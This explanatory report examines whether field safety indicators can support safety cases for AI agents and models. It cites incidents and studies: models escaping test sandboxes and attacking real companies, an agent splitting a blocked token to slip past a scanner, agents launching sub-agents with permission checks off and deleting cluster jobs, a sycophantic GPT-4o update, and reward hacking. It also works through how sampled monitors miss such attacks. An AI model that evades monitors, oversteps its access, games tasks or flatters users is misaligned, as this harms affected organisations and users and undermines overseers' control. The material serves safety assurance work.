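In one case, an employee's agent that no monitor covered started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

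| Practice | Metric | Threshold | Claim | Duty to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse safety case (Clymer and colleagues) | Expected harm, estimated from red-team tests | *T*, which the developer sets | Harm stays below *T* | Correct the deployment within a month |
| Capability thresholds (Anthropic) | Tests and expert judgement | Mostly in words | Safeguards are strong enough for the model's capabilities | Explain the risk in the next report |
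| Misuse classifiers | Score for each request or answer | A score that triggers blocking | Seldom stated as a rate | Retraining, without a published trigger |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Actions that the monitor flags | None published for the overall rate | Risk from misalignment is low | Report changes every three to six months |
| User ratings and complaints | Approval, number of reports | Usually none published | Usually none | None |

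### Eleven months with the filters off

Clymer and colleagues' safety case includes the claim that the safeguards stay in place for the whole deployment. The equivalent assumption was false at Anthropic from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

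A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged, so anyone who looked only at that record would have seen no sign of trouble. Like the dusk fleet's developer, Anthropic could have guarded against this by counting exposure separately, comparing the number of exchanges with the number that the classifiers had scored. The two numbers should have matched on every platform that was meant to have classifiers, and here they would have differed from the first day.

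Anthropic later used another model to review the old transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company then revised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", because its first Risk Report had not considered the platforms. It also concluded that similar gaps were more likely than it had thought. Field feedback is supposed to lead to such revisions of a safety case, but in this case the process took eleven months to begin.

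### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). VentureBeat (2025) reports that many of them complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

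Before the release, some expert testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off, although OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company had no specific evaluation of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement, to test this concern. It went ahead because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision. It had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it believed had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

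A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would have measured more precisely how much people liked the answers, and flattery can raise that figure while making the answers worse. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). BP made a similar mistake when it relied on injury rates at Texas City, but OpenAI's was worse because flattery could both improve the measurement and cause the harm.

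OpenAI had made no claim that the testers' unease could be evidence against. To support a claim that updates would not make the model more likely to endorse a user's mistaken or reckless ideas, OpenAI would have needed a set of such ideas to test the model on and a limit on how often it could agree with them. The testers' remarks would then have been a reason to run that test before release. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when the other results look good.

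OpenAI responded quickly and began restoring the earlier version three days after the release, whereas Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to install its school bus fix on every car. A company that runs its model on its own servers can often go back to an earlier version, which limits the harm from a missed warning as long as someone notices the problem.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

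For months in 2026, nobody at Anthropic noticed that several of its models had attacked real organisations. The attacks took place during capture-the-flag exercises, which are cybersecurity tests in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and find hidden information. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual misuse safeguards to measure what a model can do. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the exercises. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

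Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in seven runs.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its target unreachable by mistake, tried repeatedly to give up the task, then broke into a third party's machine and collected passwords | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
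| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

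The first of these incidents happened in January 2026 and the others from April onwards. Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

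That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the January incident only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The chronology supports this objection, since a competitor's disclosure prompted the search.

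Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. But Mythos 5 had also written, early in its reasoning, that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then treated the date, 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged. Researchers later re-ran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the environment was real, and it still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

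By contrast, Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in its reasoning but treated it as part of the exercise. The model acted against the company in 69% of re-runs, and this share hardly changed when researchers added more evidence that the company was real. A notice that the system was off limits reduced the share to 23%, and an explicit instruction reduced it to zero. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as possibly false statements about the environment.

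### What would have exposed the open connection sooner

The tests were safe to run without safeguards only if the environment was sealed, and Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on this one layer of defence. To check the claim that the environment is sealed, a program inside it could try to reach several outside addresses before each run. The indicator would be the number of successful attempts. Even one would refute the claim, so no statistics are needed. A check that tried the same route as the models could have found the fault before the first attack.

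Looking for attacks is far less sensitive than looking for the open connection, which was there whether or not a model used it. Of the 141,006 runs in the first review, six led to a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it.

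The monitors for internal agents would not have been a reliable substitute. According to rud.is, the cyber incidents happened in the part of the traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. The attack in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely took about 150 actions, and its monitor would have flagged about half of them if it had read them all. If the monitor sampled single actions at random, the chance of even one flag would have been

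$$1 - (1 - 0.002 \times 0.5)^{150} \approx 14\%$$

For Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions, which would reduce the chance to 0.3% for an attack of the same length. The model's reasoning had led the monitor, also a Claude model, to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50% of actions. A record of network connections would avoid this problem because it does not depend on interpretation by the model or anyone else.

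As well as isolation, the developer needs to claim that the model stays within the limits of its task, and to measure how often it does not. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. In ten runs, according to rud.is, a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. An indicator for an open connection would have shown nothing wrong in these tests, because the access was intended.

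Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misbehaviour this severe because they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement over Mythos 5 is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the difference between the two newer models. Anthropic calls any such behaviour a potential cause for concern, but has not published a rate at which it would withhold a model. The simulated rates may be higher than those in ordinary use, because the automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour.

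A weaker warning had appeared during training. Anthropic produced two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only the first on exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries. The second did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second and now considers removing the exercises a mistake. As with GPT-4o, the developer gave more weight to people's preference for a model than to a faint sign that something was wrong with it. A small decline within normal variation is weak evidence, but a developer can run more tests before deciding.

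In August, Anthropic responded to the incidents by raising its published rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Anthropic added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Raising the rating was cautious, but it was a judgement call, and no outsider could have worked out in advance how many incidents would prompt the change.

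Since then, Anthropic has required isolation checks before every cybersecurity test and built a classifier that ends a run and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It has also extended its monitoring to nearly all internal use of agents.

### What the law requires

Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice. For the most capable models, the code requires monitoring after release as part of the risk analysis. Signatories must also update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. This is the nearest legal equivalent to UL 4600's duty to revise a safety case. But the developer writes the case, and the regulator may find it hard to prove that an update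 was due unless the developer has said which measurements would undermine the case.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, ranging from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the law would not cover some of the most revealing evidence about how these models behave.

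A separate part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its life. This is closer to monitoring a vehicle in a stated ODD, because the provider has to define what the system is for. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

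California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Claude incidents probably fell outside this definition, since nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt to evade its oversight. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents.

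These state laws, like the American order on vehicle crashes, mainly require reports of individual events. Neither law requires a developer to report that a test environment was open to the internet if no model had yet used the connection to cause harm.

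## Writing a safety performance indicator for an AI agent

A coding agent is a good candidate for a UL 4600 indicator because the computer can log every command the agent runs, and its worst mistakes have visible effects. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server. In another, an agent tried to change the structure of a live database.

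### A constructed example

Suppose a company's coding agent completes 10 million tasks a month, and the company's safety case claims that the agent takes destructive action outside its permissions in no more than one task in 100,000. These figures are invented.

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Event | The agent deletes, overwrites or disables something that nobody can restore within an hour, and neither the user's request nor the organisation's written rules allowed this |
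| Exposure | Tasks, each running from a user's request to the agent's final answer |
| Data source | A log of commands, file changes and network requests that the agent cannot edit; a program flags suspicious tasks after they finish, and people review the flags |
| Threshold | No more than 112 confirmed events in 10 million tasks |
| Response | On the same day, block the agent from deleting anything outside the user's project folder; then find the cause and revise the agent, its permissions or the safety case |

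The hardest part of the event to define is "outside its permissions". *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off limits, so an agent can finish its task and still destroy something the user wanted to keep. The definition therefore separates what the user allowed from how bad the damage was. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) also scores the two separately, and ignores the agent's motive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates damage from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7.

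The company also has to decide whether to count attempts or only completed violations. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. A permission gate blocked forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and no agent got past it. Without the gate, and with neutral written instructions, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. A count of completed violations would be zero for the gated agents, which is correct as a measure of harm to users. The blocked attempts would make a useful leading indicator, because they show how much the agents' safety depends on the gate.

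Tasks can range from a one-line correction to a week of work. If the average task grows from 20 commands to 200, the agent has ten times as many chances to do damage, so the company should record the number of commands too. But reviewers should judge the task as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trying to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A reviewer who saw only one of those steps might have found nothing wrong.

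Anthropic's evidence suggests that responding to a violation by asking users to approve every risky command would achieve little. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but a technical block is still a safer choice.

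### Why almost all the flags are wrong

At exactly the allowed rate, 10 million tasks contain 100 true events. Suppose the program that reads the logs catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other tasks. It then flags 90 true events and about 10,000 harmless tasks, so fewer than 1% of its flags are real:

$$\frac{90}{90 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

The number of flags is therefore useless as an indicator. If the true rate doubled, the program would raise only 90 more flags, which is less than the count normally varies by chance from month to month. If the share of harmless tasks it flags rose from 0.1% to 0.11%, perhaps because users had adopted a new programming tool, the program would raise 1,000 more flags.

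Real detectors have similar problems. Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to decide whether a coding agent may run a command without asking the user. In Anthropic's first published tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. The 0.4% rate is per action, so a harmless task with 50 checked actions would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent.

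The 17% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 52 cases and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample omits any that nobody noticed. The miss rate depends heavily on the cases tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test in which the same system missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%). That test used 128 scenarios that varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage was possible. Some of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows ordinary edits inside a project without a check.

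In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests guardrails on this problem by giving them the same operation under different authorisations.

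A classifier that blocks actions is also a poor tool for counting the ones that get through. If the company used its detector to block actions, the detector would prevent 90 of the 100 events, and the remaining 10 would be the ones it fails to detect. The company would need another source to count those, such as users' requests to restore lost files.

### Correcting the count with human review

If people review all 10,090 flags and make no mistakes, they confirm 90 events. At 15 minutes per flag, the review takes about 2,500 hours a month, or 16 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, it costs about $150,000 a month, which is only 1.5 cents per task.

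Reviewing a random tenth of the flags would cut the review work by 90%, but the reviewers would find only about nine real events. Given chance variation in the sample, finding nine would be consistent with anywhere from about 40 to 170 real events among all the flags. That range is too wide to tell whether the agent meets the claim.

A better way to save money is to have a slower, more thorough program check the flags first. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real events, about 590 cases remain, which one person can review, but the whole process then catches 85.5% of events instead of 90%. Anthropic made a similar trade when it added a second stage to its classifier. False alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless actions, but misses rose from 6.6% to 17%.

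Reviewing flags cannot find the 10 events that the detector missed. NIST, the American standards agency, had the same problem when it searched old test records for cheating. People confirmed every case it reported, but NIST warns that its tool may have missed others. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged tasks would have about a 1% chance of including even one of the missed events. If it included none, the company could conclude only that the detector had probably missed fewer than 3,000.

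Sampling the riskier tasks more heavily works better. Suppose only 2% of tasks contain a command that deletes something outside the project folder, and 9 of the 10 missed events are among them. A sample of 10,000 of those tasks would have a 37% chance of finding at least one missed event. The company must then weight each event it finds according to the share of such tasks it sampled, or the estimate will be far too high.

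Another option is to stage destructive actions and see how many the detector catches. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, does something similar for cheating, by planting shortcuts in test tasks so that a program can reliably tell when an agent has used one. If *F* is the number of flags, *v* the share of them that reviewers confirm, and *s* the share of staged events that the detector catches, the estimated number of real events is

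$$\hat{E} = \frac{Fv}{s}$$

With 90 confirmed events and *s* at 0.9, the estimate is 100. But *s* may be too high, because staged events may be easier to catch than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic cases and 17% of real ones, although the synthetic cases were all attempts to leak data. If the company's detector caught 90% of staged events but only 60% of real ones, 150 real events would produce 90 confirmed ones. The company would estimate 100 and conclude that its agent only just met the claim, when the true rate was 50% higher.

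The threshold in the table allows for events the detector misses. An agent that exactly meets the claim would produce about 90 confirmed events a month, and by the same Poisson calculation used for vehicles, the count would exceed 112 in about 1% of months. If the true rate rose by half, the count would exceed 112 in about 98% of months. But if the detector caught only 60% of real events, the count would stay within the threshold in almost every month despite the same rise.

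The company may also be unable to read all the logs. Anthropic's study of real sessions used only accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. If businesses with the most valuable systems are the least likely to agree, the sample will leave out many of the tasks where a destructive action would do the most harm.

### What replaces the operational design domain

Users choose a coding agent's tasks, but the company can still limit which tools the agent may use, what it can reach and who may use it. Auto mode sets some of these limits. By default, the agent can read files and search freely, and it can edit files inside the project because users can undo those edits. A classifier checks nearly everything else and, without further instructions, treats only the user's current project as trusted.

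The company could make a separate claim for each such limit. It might claim one event in a million tasks for an agent confined to a project folder, and one in 100,000 for an agent that can also reach test servers. It could make no claim yet about live systems and give nobody that access. This would be a bounded deployment, with the ODD defined by access instead of roads and weather.

Users can loosen these limits, however. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, almost half of the people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules allowed any command at all or came close to it in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. A safety case that assumes the default settings would not cover those sessions, so the company has to log the settings along with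 the tasks. (Auto mode sets the broadest of these rules aside.)

The limits can also fail. Earlier models had given up, but OpenAI's long-running model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it from outside systems, and then used the weakness to post its results publicly. A claim that depends on a limit therefore needs a second claim, with its own indicator, that the limit holds.

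The mix of tasks can change even when the limits are fixed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents changed unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file management tasks, and made unrequested changes to the software environment in up to 53% of system tasks. Most of these changes would not count as destructive, but the figures show how much the rate can depend on the kind of task. The next table gives invented figures for an agent that does two kinds of task.

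| Month | Share of code edits | Share of server tasks | Events per 100,000 code edits | Events per 100,000 server tasks | Events per 100,000 tasks overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 90% | 10% | 0.5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| April | 70% | 30% | 0.5 | 5 | 1.85 |
| May | 98% | 2% | 0.7 | 7 | 0.83 |

In April the overall rate nearly doubles, although the agent is as reliable as before at each kind of task. The violation is still real, because users suffer almost twice as many destructive actions. But retraining the agent as if it had got worse would be a mistake, and limiting its access to servers would be a better response. In May the agent is 40% worse at both kinds of task, yet the overall rate falls below March's. The company can detect the decline by applying each month's rates for each kind of task to March's mix of tasks, which gives 1.33 for May.

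Splitting tasks into kinds treats all tasks within a kind as equivalent, a limit that *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) makes explicit. If users move from test servers to live ones, the rate for "server tasks" may rise even though the agent hasn't changed. Tasks of the same kind can also differ in difficulty, and according to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

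Whether agents work alone or in teams is another operating condition. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If destructive shortcuts spread the same way, one bad example could cause dozens of events at once, and a rate measured on single agents would not apply to teams.

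### Test results and rates in real use

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figure was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

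Some of this cheating would count as an event under the constructed indicator. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Still, the 0.8% rate in test runs does not translate to 800 events in every 100,000 real tasks, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and gave each the same weight, whereas most real tasks may offer no tempting shortcut. The test is good for comparing models, since they all face the same scenarios, but it cannot show that a model meets a limit of one in 100,000. Even 1,000 runs without cheating would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3% on those same scenarios, which is 300 times the limit.

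Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, is a quotation that draws a broader conclusion from the results. That conclusion may well be right, but testing it would require data on how the same models behave when the stakes are high.

Two figures for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, show how much test results and real use can differ. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the model cheated in 14.1% of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test runs. OpenAI found one kind of cheating, "calculator hacking", in about 0.035% of real ChatGPT conversations. In these cases, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different behaviours in different products, but the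 first is about 400 times the second and would have been a poor forecast of it.

The second figure comes from the most thorough comparison so far, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they counted the same kinds in real use. For some categories, they could also compare the simulation with a standard test of deliberately difficult prompts. In those categories, when a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test.

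Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but the forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. Even a typical error would matter for the constructed claim, because a forecast of 0.5 events per 100,000 tasks could mean a real rate of 2.5. The company would therefore still have to count events after release.

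One reason for the gap is that conventional tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to distinguish tests from real conversations, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The simulated conversations were much closer to the real ones. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, although the ability alone does not show that it does.

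Outsiders have less data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the simulation with public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and their predictions came within about a factor of three on average. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most connected to agents, so an outside assessor could not rely on such data to check a claim about a coding agent.

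Published figures from real coding sessions also tend to lack a usable measure of exposure. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The post does not give the share of all sessions that were flagged. If it was 1 in 1,000, 2.4% would mean 2.4 harmful sessions per 100,000, and if it was 1 in 100, it would mean 24. People who chose auto mode may also have given it different tasks, so the comparison between modes has the same problem as the March and April figures.

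Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints about agents, 622 of which involve destructive actions. Nobody knows how many tasks produced these complaints or how many similar events went unreported, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. A company can still use them to find kinds of damage that its definition of the event leaves out.

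### Claims that suit an indicator and claims that resist one

Destructive actions suit an indicator because they leave a trace, a reviewer can usually tell afterwards whether one occurred, and the company knows how many tasks its agent completed. Few claims about general-purpose AI meet all three conditions.

| Claim | What the developer could count | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely takes unauthorised destructive action | Confirmed events per 100,000 tasks | Deciding what the user authorised |
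| A safeguard stops known attacks | Staged attacks that get through each week | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
| The model rarely cheats on tasks | Confirmed cases in a sample of real tasks | Deciding which shortcuts are cheating |
| The model has no harmful aims | Attempts to evade monitoring, as a partial sign | Good behaviour is consistent with many aims |
| The model gives no useful help towards a rare catastrophe | Dangerous answers that pass the safeguards | Finding out whether an answer helped anyone |

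Calculator hacking shows that a developer can measure some cheating in real use. OpenAI could write a grading rule for it and apply the same rule before and after release. Other cases are less clear. An agent that passes a test by writing code that handles only the examples in that test has cheated, but a programmer in a hurry might have asked for such code.

For the claim about aims, suppose the company finds no attempts to evade monitoring in 10 million tasks. The model may have no harmful aims, may have had no opportunity to act on them, or may have evaded the monitoring undetected. Reading the model's written reasoning helps distinguish these explanations, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason in ways that are harder to read or learn to hide their intentions. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) therefore combined capability tests, behaviour audits, monitoring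 data and experience with similar models. It found this evidence strongly reassuring about harm that would need long, reliable and hidden effort, but less so about harm from a single action. This is a reasonable way to argue, but no single measurement would show when to withdraw the conclusion.

The claim about catastrophe is difficult for another reason. A developer can count dangerous answers that get past its safeguards, but whether an answer was useful depends on what the user already knew and did next, which the developer usually cannot see. A hundred such answers to curious students might do no harm, but one could be enough for a skilled attacker to cause a catastrophe. The developer can attach an indicator to the safeguard, as in the table, but calculating expected harm from it requires estimates like those in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which the developer cannot check by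 counting answers.

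## Whether field indicators could anchor assurance of general-purpose AI

The monthly count of unauthorised destructive actions by the constructed coding agent could play any of three roles in its safety case:

- As the main ground, the count is the reason the agent stays in service. Tests before release justified only a small launch, and the company keeps the agent running because the count has stayed within its threshold.
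- As one support among several, the count stands beside other evidence, such as tests, limits on the agent's access and a record of how engineers trained it. If the count turned out to be unreliable, the argument would be weaker but might still hold.
- As an alarm, the count can only withdraw permission. A violation restricts or stops the agent, but a good month justifies nothing, so the company needs other grounds for running it.

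An indicator must be far better to serve as the main ground for a claim than to serve in the other two roles. If the other evidence leaves a 50% chance that the claim is false, and the company wants a satisfactory reading to reduce this to 1%, the indicator must show a violation in about 99% of the cases where the claim is false. If the other evidence has already reduced the chance to 2%, an indicator that catches half of those cases is enough. An alarm that catches only a fifth of them is still useful, provided that nobody treats the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety.

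### The case for relying on the field record

Koopman and Wagner argued that, for driverless cars, correcting frequent minor events can build confidence faster than losses occur. Extending this argument to AI gives the best case for making field indicators the main ground for assurance. AI developers have some clear advantages over car companies. To support a claim of at most one event per million tasks with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 3 million tasks without an event, and the coding agent completes that many in nine days. When a model runs on the developer's servers, one set of logs can cover every user and one correction can reach them all, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

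Tests before release miss much of what happens in real use, and models can recognise most conventional tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* defends safety cases but concedes that it is particularly hard to predict whether and how these models will cause harm, because their workings are opaque and their uses open-ended. Supporters of field indicators can argue from this that if nobody can predict how people will use a model, the developer has to measure what happens.

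This argument has six premises:

1. Frequent, less serious events precede severe harm and have the same causes.
2. The developer can see those events.
3. The model and its use stay the same for long enough to count them.
4. Neither the users nor the model adapt to the measurement.
5. The developer can respond before the harm is irreversible.
6. Someone has to act on a violation, even when that costs the company money.

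Where a premise fails, the same indicator may still be useful as a support or an alarm.

### What safety engineers think of the transfer

In the podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, Koopman says that the lessons from robotaxis apply to anything with AI in it. He is talking about embodied AI, which controls physical machines, and is not proposing that a chatbot's safety case should rest on indicators. But his newsletter, *Autonomous System Safety*, lists harmful content from generative AI among its safety concerns.

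In the slides for *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (2025), Koopman asks who or what prevents misuse and deliberate abuse, and who or what responds when a system leaves the environment that its safety case covers. A robotaxi company can at least begin to answer, for example with a car that stops safely when it starts to snow. The questions are harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, who has usually not defined an environment that the model could leave and who faces deliberate abuse as one of the main hazards.

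*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes this as a difference between two kinds of safety work. Traditional engineers work on "downstream" safety, which assesses a system in its context of use, such as a car in its ODD. Frontier AI work mostly concerns "upstream" safety, which covers a model's properties beyond any one application, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. UL 4600's indicators come from downstream safety. They suit the coding agent's destructive actions because these happen in a known setting, but they are much harder to apply to a model's general ability to evade control.

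Feakins and colleagues believe that many safety engineering techniques can transfer to AI, but that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the underlying practice. Researchers recommend safety cases partly because other industries have used them successfully. That success is a much weaker reason to use them for AI if the AI versions leave out the techniques those industries relied on. It is weaker still for field indicators, because nobody has yet validated UL 4600's full feedback loop on the road.

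Some AI safety researchers doubt the whole idea of using safety cases. Feakins and colleagues discuss two objections. One is that safety cases distort people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The other comes from a paper by Bowen and colleagues, who fear that a developer would need only one convincing safety case and could then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case meets both objections because it covers the system's whole life.

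This reply describes good practice, but a company under pressure may still produce a document that only confirms what it has already decided. Indicators give some protection because the company has to write down, before it sees the data, which result would count against its claim. Supporters of safety cases have not yet worked out how to do this for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* lists when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment as a question for further research.

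### Whether severe harm comes with frequent warnings

It is quite plausible that minor and severe accidents by agents share causes. An agent that misjudges what its user has allowed may overwrite a scratch file in one task and a live database in another. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage. A developer that uses leading indicators should count it as a hazard much earlier, so that it can learn from mistakes that do little harm.

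However, the damage from a mistake depends on what the agent can reach, which can change suddenly. Suppose a company's agent causes 100 destructive events a month and 1 in 1,000 of them hits a critical system, which means one severe event every ten months. If the company then connects the agent to live databases and the share rises to 1 in 50, there will be two severe events a month, even though the total is still 100. Counting events separately for each level of access would help, much as carmakers should compare hard braking on similar roads. The company would still have to show that minor and severe events rise and fall together, and the evidence on this from driving is mixed.

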